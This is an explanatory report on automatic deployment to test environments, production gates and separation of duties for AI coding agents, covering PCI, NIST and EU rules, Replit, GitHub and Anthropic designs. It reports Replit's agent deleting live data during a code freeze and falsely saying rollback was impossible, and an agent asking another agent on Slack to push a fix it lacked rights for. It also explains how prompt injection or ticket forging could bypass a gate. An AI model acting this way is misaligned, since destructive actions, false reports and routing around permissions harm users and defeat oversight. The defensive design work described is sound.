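# Automatic deployment to test environments and independent checks before production release

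## Where the separation comes from and what the rules require

Most organisations that write software run several copies of it. Production is the environment that serves real users or acts on real data. A test environment is any environment the team keeps separate from production to try out changes. Many teams deploy changes to test environments automatically, without approval, but require a check by another party before a change reaches production. This practice is older than AI coding tools, and rules for card payments, government systems and banks all require some version of it. The author of a change may now be an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step work with tools, such as editing code or calling a deployment service. Much of the wording in those rules assumes that the author and the checker are people.

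### The path of one change

A web shop might charge some customers twice for delivery when they edit their basket. A developer corrects the fault in three lines of code on her own machine, where the change affects nobody else. She then opens a pull request, which submits the change for review before it joins the main code. A colleague can read the three lines, comment on them, and accept or refuse them. An agent's fix would reach review the same way, since its output is also a proposed change to files.

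The pull request starts the pipeline, the automated sequence that builds, tests and deploys a change. Building turns the source files into the package that will run. The pipeline can compute a digest of that package, a short fingerprint that changes when the file changes, and can attach provenance, a signed record of the sources and build process that produced it. The pipeline then runs automated tests, small programs that fill an imaginary basket, edit it and check that the total is correct. If a test fails, the pipeline stops and the developer is told within minutes.

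If they all pass, the pipeline deploys the software, which means it installs a version in an environment. The first is usually a development environment, where several people's work is combined for the first time and things often break. Next is staging, the test environment most like production, where a tester or an automated test can buy things with a fake card. Teams differ on whether the colleague accepts the pull request before or after these steps, but the deployments themselves don't need anyone's approval.

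Putting a version into production is a production release, and it must first pass the production gate, a control that blocks the release until stated conditions hold. These conditions might include passing tests, a colleague's review, and an approved change ticket, which is a record in a change-management system that names the change, its state and its approver. At least one condition should be independent verification, a check by a party that did not make the change and is not controlled by the party that did. A careful team also makes the gate fail closed, so the release does not go ahead if the ticket system is down and the check cannot run. If the three lines still do harm, the team can perform a rollback, which returns production to an earlier version.

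The rules treat staging and production so differently because a mistake does more harm in production. Suppose the correction is wrong and removes delivery charges. In staging, the tester sees a total that is too low, and the team learns about the error without losing money. Requiring permission for every such attempt would slow the learning down and prevent very little harm, particularly with an agent that may need twenty attempts to get something working. In production, the company sends out parcels at a loss until somebody notices, and a rollback repairs the software but does not bring back the parcels already sent.

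The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the rulebook for organisations that handle card data, includes guidance that vulnerable code is also far harder and more expensive to deal with after release. The same guidance warns that test environments change constantly and are often less secure than production. A mistake in a test environment therefore stays inexpensive to fix only as long as it cannot spread beyond that environment.

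### Two people for one payment

Separation of duties, also called segregation of duties, came to software from accounting. It means dividing a task so that no single party can complete a consequential action alone. For example, one clerk prepares a payment to a supplier, and a second person, who had no hand in preparing it, approves it. In its guidance on production access, the PCI Security Standards Council calls the separation "a key internal control concept to protect an entity's assets" and gives the same reasons for it as accountants do: review catches errors, and fraud becomes harder because two people would have to collude to hide it.

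Errors are the common case, such as when the clerk types an extra zero. The approver will notice if she looks at the invoice and has not misunderstood it in the same way as the clerk. In a case of fraud, the clerk is paying a company that he secretly owns. Even an inattentive approver helps somewhat here, because the clerk cannot know in advance whether she will check. He has to risk being caught or bring her into the scheme.

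Separating duties also helps when an honest and competent clerk's password is stolen. Attackers often take over an existing account and then increase its privileges, as the PCI Security Standards Council observes in its rules on user accounts. If duties are separate, the thief gets a login that can prepare payments but not approve them. This protection depends on the thief not having the approver's credentials as well, and hardly at all on her judgement.

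So the second party needs attention and a fresh view to guard against one of the three harms, separate interests to guard against another, and separate credentials to guard against the third. An organization can easily provide one of these and assume it has provided the others. A developer with two accounts has some protection against a stolen password but none against her own mistakes. Two copies of the same AI model with separate credentials could well have the same problem, since whatever led the first to misread the task may also mislead the second.

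### A person's decision or a passing test

Teams that automate this path follow one of two practices with confusingly similar names. In continuous delivery, the pipeline gets every passing change ready for release, and a person decides on each production release. In continuous deployment, every change that passes the automated checks goes to production without that decision. The two pipelines can be identical up to staging. The common abbreviation CI/CD is ambiguous because "CD" can stand for either practice. "CI" stands for continuous integration, the practice of frequently merging and testing everyone's changes.

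Separation of duties depends on whether two parties must take part in a change, not on whether a person makes the final decision to release it. Continuous delivery, in which a person decides on each release, lacks separation if the developer who wrote a change can also release it. In continuous deployment, changes that pass the checks are released automatically. Duties are still separated if a colleague must accept every pull request and neither the author nor the colleague can alter the pipeline's checks, because nobody can then release a change alone.

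When a team releases software without a manual approval step, much depends on who can edit the checks. In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) distinguish two kinds of authority. Data-plane authority covers work inside one run of the pipeline, such as generating a patch or rerunning a test. Control-plane authority covers the pipeline's own configuration, the deployment policies and the approval gates. An agent with both could write a change and then rewrite the conditions for releasing it, in effect approving its own work. Barnes and colleagues looked at research prototypes and commercial platforms and found none that hands over control-plane authority without human approval. Part of their evidence is vendors' documentation, which they concede may be incomplete or biased by marketing.

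They also found that the safety of these systems comes mainly from the controls around the agent (pull requests, repository permissions, policy gates), and that none of the systems they reviewed relies on formal verification of the agent's behaviour. If so, the rules that prescribe those controls matter more with agents than they did before.

### Five sets of rules

The payment card standard has the most specific wording. Version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, was still current when the PCI Security Standards Council asked for comments on it in the summer of 2026. The broadest text is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies work from it, and many private firms also use it. NIST issued a minor update in August 2025 that did not alter the controls on separation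 of duties or on changes.

For banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU, the relevant text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which supplies the technical detail for the EU's law on digital operational resilience. A correction that Regulation Tomorrow (2025) dates to 15 May 2025 amends its article on incident management and does not affect changes to software. Firms seek certification of their information security against the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 governs financial reporting by companies listed in the United States and, unlike the other two, has no clause on software releases.

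The four technical texts largely agree on keeping environments apart. Under requirement 6.5.3 of the card standard, a firm must separate pre-production environments from production and enforce the separation with access controls. The separation may be logical or physical, so a firm can use the same machines for both if a weakness on one side cannot harm the other. Under NIST's equivalent, control CM-4(1), an organisation analyses changes in a separate test environment before they go into operation, looking for flaws, incompatibility and "intentional malice". ISO 27001 also has a control for separating development, test and production environments.

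The European Commission's rules are more detailed. Article 8(2) requires the separation to cover all the components of an environment, including accounts, data and connections. Article 16(5) lets test environments store production data only if it is anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised. Article 16(6) allows an exception for specific tests over limited periods, after approval. Requirement 6.5.5 of the card standard is similar but narrower, and keeps live card numbers out of test environments unless those environments have the full protection of the standard. The Commission allows testing in production, provided that the firm identifies each instance, gives reasons, limits the time and obtains approval.

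None of this depends on who wrote the change. Separating two environments restricts an agent's deployment just as it restricts a developer's, so these clauses cover agents as written.

The clauses on approving a change are nearly as uniform. Requirement 6.5.1 of the card standard says each production change needs a stated reason, a record of its security impact, testing, documented approval by "authorized parties" and a way to return to a secure state. An assessor picks recent changes and traces them back to their records. NIST requires review and approval in CM-3. Its enhancement CM-3(1) calls for automated mechanisms that prohibit changes until the designated approvals arrive, which amounts to a production gate. ISO 27001 is more general and requires change-management procedures.

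Article 17 of the EU regulation applies to all changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems or security parameters. The European Commission explains in the preamble that changes carry risk regardless of their scale, so a three-line change to a shopping basket's code would not be exempt because of its size. The amount of testing may vary, because Article 16(2) ties it to how critical the system is. Even emergency changes need safeguards at the time, and assessment and approval afterwards.

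### Persons, roles or functions

The texts differ on who must be separate from whom. The noun each one uses for these parties determines whether an agent counts as one of them.

NIST's controls refer mainly to people. Control AC-5 requires an organisation to identify the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and to set access rights accordingly. The organisation decides which duties those are. The discussion under AC-5 uses the broader phrase "individuals or roles". CM-5(4), an enhancement for selected components, is stricter. It allows a change only if "two qualified individuals approve and implement" it, and both must have the expertise to judge the change and be accountable for it. NIST also suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. On a plain reading, neither of the two individuals can be an agent.

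The same catalogue does cover programs in its least-privilege control, AC-6, which applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users". That phrase describes a coding agent rather well. An organisation that follows the catalogue must therefore restrict what its agent can access, but it cannot count the agent's approval as one of the two required. CM-5(4) leaves no room to argue otherwise, although AC-5's looser wording about roles leaves some.

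The card standard uses different nouns in different requirements. Requirement 6.5.4 separates "roles and functions" between production and pre-production, so that only reviewed and approved changes are deployed. This wording can cover an agent, because a firm can assign a role to a program. However, for firms with few staff, the PCI Security Standards Council accepts one person in several roles if additional procedures provide accountability. Its example is a developer with an administrator's account in development and a separate, less powerful account in production. That arrangement helps protect against a stolen password, but it does not provide a second person to check the developer's work.

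Requirement 6.2.3 allows code review to be manual, automated or a mixture of the two. Requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only if the review is manual. It requires reviewers to be "individuals other than the originating code author" and also requires management approval. Management can mean anyone with formal accountability for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer, so manual review of code written by a human involves three people.

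The wording gives odd results when the author is an agent. The developer who told the agent what to write is, literally, an individual other than the author, so she could review what is in effect her own work. The management approval would still involve somebody else. If the firm relies on automated review alone, 6.2.3.1 no longer applies, which leaves only the approval by "authorized parties" under 6.5.1. The PCI Security Standards Council says in its guidance that these should be individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand the change, but the requirement itself doesn't use the word "individuals". By contrast, the Council's guidance on the scripts that run in a payment page expressly allows authorisation by an automated workflow. Requirement 6.5.1 neither expressly allows a program to approve ordinary releases nor bans it outright.

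The EU regulation avoids the difficulty by separating parts of the organisation. Article 17(1)(b) requires mechanisms to ensure "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from the functions that request and implement them. The preamble gives conflicts of interest and objectivity as the reasons. A function here is a part of the firm with a task, like the risk management function mentioned elsewhere in the regulation, and a change belongs to the function that requested it whether a person or an agent wrote it. A developer who instructs an agent and then approves its work therefore does not meet the requirement.

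The EU wording may also be stricter than the American texts for ordinary human teams, because two developers on the same team are two individuals but probably not two independent functions. However, Article 17 does not require the approving function to work manually, so an automated approver is conceivable if the developers have no control over it. Article 21(b) supports this reading because it forbids combinations of access rights that could be used to circumvent controls, whoever holds them. A clear example would be an agent's account that could both write a change and release it. Article 20(1) also requires unique identification of "natural persons and systems", so an agent should not use someone else's identity.

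ISO 27001 is the least specific. Its control on segregation covers conflicting duties and conflicting areas of responsibility, without specifying what kind of party holds them. That wording easily covers an agent, along with almost any arrangement that an auditor finds reasonable. NIST publishes a table matching its own controls to the ISO standard, but cautions against treating matched entries as equivalent. The segregation controls illustrate why, since NIST's refers to "individuals" and ISO's only to "duties".

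Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes management responsible for internal control over financial reporting and requires it to assess that control every year. If a program calculates revenue, anyone who can change the program unobserved can change the accounts, so auditors look at who can change it and who approves the change. This separation comes from audit practice and is not in the text of the Act. The Act does require the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify the reports. A company may therefore use an agent to operate a control, but the agent cannot be held accountable for it.

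The card standard's wording is the most likely to change soon. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments* describes the consultation as the beginning of the next iteration, and the Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) set the comment period at 3 June to 20 July 2026. Outside the standard, the Council's *AI Principles* notes that AI in payment systems now extends to agents that people do not directly manage, and offers high-level principles for deploying them. The Council's earlier guidance, from March 2025, covers AI in compliance assessments, and Wolf & Company's *What the PCI Security Standards Council's AI Guidance Means for Assessors* (2025) summarizes its main theme as AI being a tool and not an assessor. Assessing a firm once a year differs from approving a release, so this guidance does not settle whether a program may be an authorized party under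 6.5.1, but it suggests that the Council would want a person's name on the approval.

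## Isolating test environments and limiting what an agent can reach

A mistake in a test environment can reach production by four common routes. The test environment may use production's data, have a network connection to production's systems, hold a credential (a password, key or token) that production accepts, or run under an account that also has rights in production. Leaving even one route open can let a mistake through. Separate networks, for instance, are little help if both environments write to the same database.

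Many teams have worked for years with gaps of this kind, because a developer who knows that a password opens the live database can avoid using it. A gap that never mattered in practice can become a problem when an agent starts work, because the agent may try whatever its tools allow when its first attempt fails, and may try several things in a minute.

### Shared data and the Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a company's live data because development and production shared one database. Replit is a service on which people build and host apps by describing what they want. The company, SaaStr, runs a community for software businesses and was building an app for it. SaaStr says the agent had direct access to the production database during development sessions. The team had not realized that its preview and development databases were the same.

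After nine days of work, some database queries came back empty, and the agent deleted 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles from the live data. SaaStr had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent about it eleven times in capital letters. But the warnings were only text in a conversation, so the agent could still write to the database. SaaStr says Replit's design at the time made a real freeze impossible to enforce.

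SaaStr got the data back, although the agent had told Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database. In a post of 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked, while Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. SaaStr thinks the agent made the false statement partly because it lacked access to Replit's documentation on backups. The team nearly gave up on recoverable data because of that statement, which is a good reason to test backups in advance and to check an agent's claims about them.

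Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July that such a deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically and, according to The Stack, added that staging environments were on the way. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation was then a beta feature.

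According to Replit's documentation, every app now has two databases, one for development and one for production. The app's code finds its database through a setting called DATABASE_URL, which contains the development database's address in the agent's session and the production database's address in the published app. The same code can therefore run in both places while the agent's experiments affect only development data. Replit also blocks the agent from modifying the production database, though for most apps the agent can still view live data through a read-only copy.

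A read-only copy stops an agent from deleting customer records, but the agent can still leak any records it reads. The rules on production data in test environments exist to prevent such leaks. The European Commission requires this data to be anonymised or otherwise disguised, which would be hard to reconcile with letting an agent read live records during development, even if the test environment never stores them.

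Some changes still have to move from development to production, where they can delete data even if the agent never touches production. When a user publishes an app, Replit also applies any changes in the development database's structure to the production database. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when Replit asks, Replit treats the old column as removed and drops its data. Replit reduces this risk by flagging changes that could remove data, offering a test on a migrated copy of production, and waiting for the user's approval.

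Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied the address of its database, so the original, the copy and their published versions all used the same database. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the SaaStr deletion. Replit's automatic separation still covers only the databases it manages. Users can connect an app to another database, and Replit's documentation explains how to check which one an app is using.

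### Networks

A test environment with its own database can still do harm if it can call other live systems. For example, if the web shop's staging environment is connected to the real warehouse, a tester's order with a fake card might lead staff to pack a parcel for an address that doesn't exist. The shop probably has similar connections to its email and payment services, and the team may not notice one until a test uses it. The usual remedy is to block connections from test environments to production by default and provide stand-ins, such as a simulated warehouse that accepts orders and does nothing with them.

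An agent also needs limits on its internet access. One reason is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or bug report, and the agent follows them. The instructions might tell it to send the company's source code to a stranger's server. GitHub puts its Copilot cloud agent behind a firewall by default, citing the risks of malicious instructions and surprising behaviour from the agent itself.

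Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricts its own agents in a similar way. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, explains that its developers write code on remote virtual machines, from which agents can connect only to approved addresses. Clinton says that if an injected instruction causes an agent to send data out, the agent can do so only through a small set of monitored services. These services need monitoring because an attacker can send stolen data through an approved service as easily as through any other.

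The choice of machine can weaken these limits. Copilot cloud agent normally runs on a machine hosted by GitHub, in a new environment that GitHub destroys after each session. A team can use its own machines instead, and GitHub's *Organization runner controls for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) mentions access to internal resources as one reason to do so. An agent on a machine inside the company's network may be able to reach everything that machine can. Since April 2026, an organisation's administrators have been able to choose one type of machine for all their projects and lock that choice, which stops a single team from moving its agent inside the network to save time.

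In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its models gain access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed the misconfiguration, so the isolation of a test environment also needs to be checked.

A simple check is a job that runs inside the test environment, tries to connect to production, and raises an alarm if the connection succeeds. It is worth running regularly, because an engineer who changes the network for an unrelated reason can reopen a route to production without realising it.

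### Credentials and GitHub's hold on workflows

Network rules alone cannot stop a staging job from making a production release, because the pipeline has to connect to the systems that install software in both environments. Whether the job can make that release then depends on the credential it holds. If one token works for both environments, a wrong word in a command can release an untested version to customers.

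Pipelines often pass credentials to a job as environment variables, which are named settings that any program in the job can read. An agent on a shared runner, a machine that executes pipeline jobs, can read those variables and configuration files, and a malicious input could trick it into revealing them (InfoQ, 2026). GitHub's design for agents inside pipelines therefore runs each one in a separate temporary environment with read-only access. The agent can make changes only through a controlled output such as a pull request or a comment.

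Copilot cloud agent is subject to comparable limits. A team can store secrets for its workflows, the automated sequences in GitHub's pipeline service, Actions, but GitHub does not make these secrets available in the agent's sessions. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, which uses the agent's earlier name, adds that the agent receives only the secrets a team has set aside for it and can access only the repository, or code store, in which it is working.

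However, keeping secrets out of the session does not protect them when the agent's code runs again after the session ends. Suppose the agent fixes the web shop's basket and adds an automated test to its pull request. The agent had no deployment token when it wrote the test, but the workflow that runs the test may have one, which the test can read and use like any other program there. An injected instruction could lead the agent to write such a test deliberately, or a confused agent could write one that calls the real deployment service by mistake.

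For this reason, GitHub holds the workflows on Copilot's changes until a person with write access to the repository approves them. GitHub treats outside contributors to open-source projects the same way, according to its *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*. The approver is supposed to read the changes first, and GitHub advises particular care with edits to workflow files, which determine what the pipeline does and which secrets it uses. An agent that could edit these files and run them without review would have some of what Barnes and colleagues call control-plane authority.

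The hold slows the agent. If someone must approve each attempt, an agent that starts at six in the evening may achieve nothing before morning. The hold also means that deployment to test environments is no longer automatic, at least where a workflow performs the deployment. It may add little safety, because a developer who has approved nineteen runs that afternoon is unlikely to read the twentieth carefully.

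In March 2026 GitHub added a setting that lets repository administrators skip the approval, so that workflows run immediately. Approval is still required by default. GitHub warns in its documentation that without approval, unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access to the repository or obtain Actions secrets.

A team can skip the approval with little risk if its workflows only run tests and have no secrets or permission to change anything. But if one of them carries a production token, skipping the approval lets code that nobody has read reach that token. GitHub applies the setting to a whole repository, so a team that wants fast tests is better off first moving its valuable secrets into workflows that start only after somebody has accepted the pull request.

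### One deployment server per environment

Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment* gives a worked example of that arrangement, as part of a playbook for using its coding agent, Claude Code, in a pipeline. The example is an insurer's customer portal with development, staging and production environments. The agent receives tools, which are named operations it can call, instead of a command line and a set of passwords. It receives them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to other software.

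Each environment has its own deployment server, and all three servers offer the same tools. The release tool installs a given version. The status tool waits until five minutes after the latest release and then reports how often each part of the portal has returned a server error. The rollback tool restores the previous version.

The staging job starts when a change reaches the main code, which the agent can change only through a pull request. The pipeline starts Claude Code with an instruction to install the new version in staging, call the status tool, and roll back if any part of the portal has an error rate above 1%. Apart from a key for the AI model, the only credential in the job is the token for the staging server. If the agent calls the production server, the server rejects the call because the job has no valid token for it. This holds even if the agent misreads its task or follows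 an injected instruction.

The job has a second limit in Claude Code itself, a list of tools the agent may call without asking anyone. The list contains the three staging tools. Claude Code normally asks a person before making a call outside the list, but nobody is watching an automated job, so the job uses a mode that refuses such calls.

This list is the reason for having separate servers. If the insurer had a single server whose release tool took the environment as an argument, the staging job would need permission to call that tool. But a permission rule of this kind can name only the server and the tool, not restrict the arguments, so a rule that allowed releases to staging would also allow releases to production. With three servers, the two operations are different tools, and the list can include the staging tool without the production tool.

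The insurer could also have put differently named tools on one server, such as one for releasing to staging and another for releasing to production. That would solve the problem with the rule, but the staging job would then log in to a server that can change production, and safety would depend on how carefully that server distinguished between callers. Separate servers let the insurer issue a separate token for each.

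Anthropic also recommends running each agent job in a container, a closed-off space with its own files and processes on a shared machine, with rules governing its network connections. The job's tokens should be short-lived and limited in scope, and it should have no production credentials by default. If someone steals a token that expires within an hour and only gives access to staging, they have little time to use it and can't use it to reach production.

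A team copying this design would need to address three weak points. The pipeline's configuration file gives the job its staging token, so anyone who can edit that file might be able to add the production token too. To prevent this, the insurer would have to store the production token where the staging job cannot request it or restrict who can edit the file, and preferably do both. The list of tools has a similar weakness, which an organisation can reduce by making Claude Code follow only centrally managed rules. The three servers have addresses on the same host, so the example separates credentials and permissions but does not by itself separate networks.

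Anthropic's playbook is a vendor's guidance for its own product. The insurer is an illustration, and the playbook reports no results from a company that has used the design. Its reasoning about tokens holds for any agent, since it relies only on a server that refuses callers without valid credentials. Its reasoning about tool names applies less widely, because a product whose permission rules could restrict a tool's arguments would have less need for separate servers, though separate tokens would still be worth having.

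### Service identities

A token proves an identity, and the rights belong to that identity. A service identity is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. If the insurer's staging and production jobs shared a service identity, their tokens might well carry the same rights, and separating them would achieve little. Each environment therefore needs its own service identity, with rights only in that environment.

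Teams often find it easier to let an agent use the account of the developer who started it. The agent then has all her rights, including any production access she keeps for emergencies. The logs also become much less useful because they show her name beside everything the agent did. In Anthropic's playbook, each automated run uses the agent's own identity, which separates its actions in the log from those of the engineer who triggered the run. GitHub records Copilot as the author of its changes and the developer who assigned the task as co-author.

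Even a separate identity with few rights may not contain an agent that can communicate with other agents. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigates faults in production. It could only read production logs, write new documents and post in the company's chat channels, so it could not deploy a fix. After the company upgraded the underlying model, the agent asked another Claude agent on Slack, which could write code, to push the fix. Nobody had told it to do this, and a person caught the attempt at review.

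The permission to post messages gave the first agent indirect use of the second agent's rights, though it had looked harmless. Clinton concludes that a company should limit what an agent can access and do, rather than rely on a model's instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do. This is a company's account of its own systems, but the company has little to gain from inventing the episode. A review of what an agent can reach has to include the agents it can message and what those agents can do.

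GitHub's hold on workflows also gives some protection against such chains. Copilot can run on a schedule or in response to an event, and a pull request it opens this way could trigger another automated task. The workflows on that pull request still don't run until someone with write access approves them, unless the team has turned off the approval requirement.

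## How the production gate decides

Isolation keeps an agent's failed attempts away from customers, but finished work eventually has to reach production, and the production gate controls when. At its simplest, the gate is a short rule that a program applies to every release request. The program checks the environment, the version, the requester and any record of approval, then allows the release, denies it, or asks a person and waits. The rule also needs a default for when an input is missing or the check breaks, and a careless default can let through releases that the rest of the rule would stop.

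### The rule for the insurer's portal

Anthropic gives a complete rule for the insurer's customer portal, the example in which development, staging and production each have their own deployment server. The rule is a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before it carries out an agent's tool call. This hook runs before every call to a release tool on any of the three servers. In outline:

```
to decide on a release (environment, version, requester, ticket):

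  development:
      allow

  staging:
      if the requester is the pipeline, working from the main code: allow
      otherwise: ask the engineer

  production:
      if there is no ticket: deny, and name the route to approval
      look up the ticket in the change-management system
      if its state is "approved" and its version matches: allow
      otherwise: deny, and name the route to approval

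  anything else:
      deny

if this check cannot start, breaks or times out: deny
```

The version in the example is 4f2c9e1, a code that identifies one exact state of the source files. The rule gives these answers for it:

| Environment | Request to release 4f2c9e1 | Answer | Whose approval counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Any | Allow | Nobody's |
| Staging | From an engineer's own session | Ask | The engineer's |
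| Staging | From the pipeline, after an approved merge | Allow | The person who accepted the merge |
| Production | No ticket | Deny | None given |
| Production | Ticket approved for another version | Deny | None for this version |
| Production | Ticket approved for 4f2c9e1 | Allow | The release manager's |
| Production | The check cannot run | Deny | None the gate can confirm |

The outcome of a staging request depends on who makes it. When an engineer's agent tries to release 4f2c9e1 to staging, she sees a prompt with the version and an instruction to approve only if she owns the release. The prompt guards against accidents, such as an agent replacing the version a tester is using. Staging doesn't need independent verification, so she can confirm her own action.

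Nobody can answer a prompt in the pipeline, and Claude Code treats an ask as a denial. A rule that always asked would block every pipeline release to staging, so the hook allows releases that the pipeline makes from the main code. A change enters the main code only after somebody has accepted its pull request, and Anthropic counts that acceptance as approval for staging.

Asking would not work for production either, because Claude Code can ask only the person running the session, and the insurer wants the release manager to decide. The release manager may not be available at the time, so the hook checks for an approved change ticket as evidence that they have already decided.

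The approved ticket must be for the version being released. Suppose the release manager approved a ticket last week for version 9b03d7a, and the agent submits it with 4f2c9e1. The hook denies the release because the release manager approved different code. The gate in an earlier edition, Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, would have missed the mismatch because it checked only that somebody had set a release authorization, not which version the authorization was for. It also identified production releases by looking for the words "deploy" and "production" in the agent's command, and did not block any other command. The newer hook denies any release tool it has no rule for, so if the insurer adds a fourth environment and forgets to update the script, releases to that environment fail until somebody updates it.

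The newer rule still relies on the change-management system for some checks. The gate reads the approver's name from the ticket but doesn't compare it with the requester's or the author's. If the ticket system lets an engineer approve her own ticket, the gate will allow her release without any separation of duties. The rule also doesn't limit how often the agent can use a ticket. If the team rolls back 4f2c9e1 because of a fault, the ticket still matches, and the agent could release the same faulty version again unless somebody has closed the ticket. A matching version code also doesn't prove that the installed files came from that version, which requires a separate check on the files.

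### When the check cannot run

Gates usually break for ordinary reasons. Somebody moves a script, an update removes a program the script relies on, or the ticket system takes too long to respond. A gate that fails open lets releases through when these faults occur. People may not notice for weeks, because releases continue as normal.

The insurer's gate fails closed in several cases. Claude Code blocks the release if the hook can't start or takes too long. If the hook starts but a program it needs is missing, the hook blocks the release and leaves a message to tell the platform team, the group that maintains the company's development tools. The gate also denies the release if the ticket system doesn't return a matching ticket, whatever the reason.

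The pipeline has a further safeguard in how it grants permission. In staging, the release tool is on the list of tools the agent may call without asking. In production, Anthropic leaves it off the list, and the job refuses unlisted tools, so a release can go ahead only if the hook expressly allows it. If the insurer had instead listed the release tool and relied on the hook to object, any fault that stopped the hook from running would have let the agent release to production.

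Because the gate fails closed, the insurer can't release anything to production if the ticket system is down for an afternoon, not even a repair for a fault that is hurting customers at the time. This is one reason the rollback tool, whose use the team approved in advance, stays on the production list. The case for failing closed is much weaker in the development environment. Anthropic's setting blocks releases to all three environments when the hook can't start, so a broken script would also stop harmless experiments. A team could reasonably choose to fail open in development.

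### Refusals and the records behind them

The engineer sees the reason for an "ask" decision, but the reason for a denial goes to the agent, so the wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. If the agent learns only that its call failed, it may try again or look for another way to get the version into production, because it still has a task to finish. The insurer's refusal message therefore includes the address for opening a change ticket, the version the ticket must cover, and an instruction to wait for the release manager's approval before calling the release tool again with the ticket number. The agent can pass this on to the engineer and stop.

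Anthropic's script has a small flaw. If the ticket system doesn't respond, the script refuses the release and reports that the ticket is not approved for this version, just as it would for an unapproved ticket. An engineer could then open a second ticket for a version the release manager approved an hour ago. A separate message for failed lookups would avoid the confusion.

An agent that receives a helpful refusal also learns what evidence would satisfy the gate. If it has permission to edit tickets, it could follow the instructions by opening a ticket, marking it approved and releasing the version. It might do so without intending to deceive anyone, because approval was the next step toward finishing. Anthropic points out that the gate therefore works only if the agent has no write access to the tickets that the hook checks.

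That restriction has to cover more than the approval field. An agent could bypass the gate just as effectively by changing the version on an approved ticket as by forging an approval. It could also ask another agent that can edit tickets to make the change, much as Anthropic's fault-finding agent asked a colleague agent on Slack to push a fix.

A team may want the agent to fill in the ticket, since describing a change is tedious and the agent already has the details. A looser arrangement could safely allow this if the system lets the agent submit requests but not approve them, and cancels an approval whenever anyone later edits the ticket.

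### Where the check runs

Anthropic's hook runs wherever Claude Code runs, which is usually the engineer's computer when she starts the session herself. Its result depends on that computer's settings, files and programs, many of which she controls. An engineer can switch off a hook in a project's settings, so Anthropic recommends putting essential gates in settings that the platform team manages centrally and keeping the script in a folder that only an administrator can change. Anthropic concedes that even then, an engineer can change the result, including for production, by altering the conditions in which the script runs. The hook also doesn't check releases made without Claude Code.

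The production deployment server is a better place for the decisive check because every release has to pass through it, provided the company has closed other routes into production. Anthropic advises having this server check the change ticket too. The server would look up the ticket itself and refuse any release without a match, whatever the result of the check on the requester's machine. This protects production from a tampered or misconfigured computer as well as from an agent's mistakes.

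The hook on the engineer's machine is still useful when the server has its own check. It stops the agent from sending production a request that the server would reject, and it can explain how to get approval in terms the agent can use. A team that has time to build only one of the two should build the server check. Going without the hook is inconvenient, but without the server check, protecting production would depend on every engineer's computer.

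The server's check also has to fail closed, and somebody has to be able to change it. Anyone who can edit that check can release anything, so the insurer should review changes to the gate at least as strictly as changes to the portal. No one should be able to both write a change to the portal and alter the rule that would have stopped it.

The server is also a good place to record decisions. Claude Code can log when it allows or blocks a call, but Anthropic notes that older builds leave no record when a centrally managed hook blocks an agent's direct tool call. Anthropic suggests measuring how long people wait at each gate, and how many violations reached production before and after the team introduced the gate. Long waits matter because they give engineers a reason to look for ways to bypass the gate.

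### GitHub's deployment environments

Teams that use GitHub's pipeline service can use its built-in gate. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* defines an environment as a set of rules and secrets, which a team usually names after the real environment it protects. A pipeline job that refers to an environment can't start or read the environment's secrets until it satisfies the rules. If the production token is one of those secrets, the job has no credential for logging in to production until it is approved. GitHub enforces the rules on its own service instead of on an engineer's computer.

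A team can name up to six people or teams as required reviewers, but only one of them has to approve. Adding reviewers therefore makes approval quicker to get without making the check stricter, and a team can't require two approvals by listing two people. Reviewers need only read access to the repository. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the workflow fails if a reviewer rejects the job.

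A separate option bars whoever started a deployment from approving it. Before this option was introduced in October 2023, a required reviewer could start a deployment and then approve it alone, as GitHub's *Actions* (2023) explains. Teams have to switch the option on. It compares the approver with the person who started the deployment, who is not always the author of the change. A developer could therefore write a change, have a colleague start the deployment, perhaps only by pressing a button, and then approve it herself.

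The waiting period can be from one minute to 43,200 minutes (30 days). It gives people time to notice a mistake and cancel, but does not require anyone to look. It starts when the job is triggered, so a one-hour wait adds no delay if the reviewer takes two hours to approve.

GitHub also supports a check like the insurer's ticket check. With a custom protection rule, GitHub sends a request to an outside service, which can automatically approve or reject the deployment. For example, a change-management system such as ServiceNow could look for an approved ticket. GitHub's documentation still describes the feature as a public preview that may change.

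Several of GitHub's defaults are more permissive than the insurer's. Administrators can bypass the rules unless the team forbids it. GitHub provides a field for them to explain why, but the release goes ahead without a second person's approval. A team can restrict production deployments to protected branches, which have rules on who may change them and how. But if the repository has no branch protection rules, that restriction lets every branch deploy.

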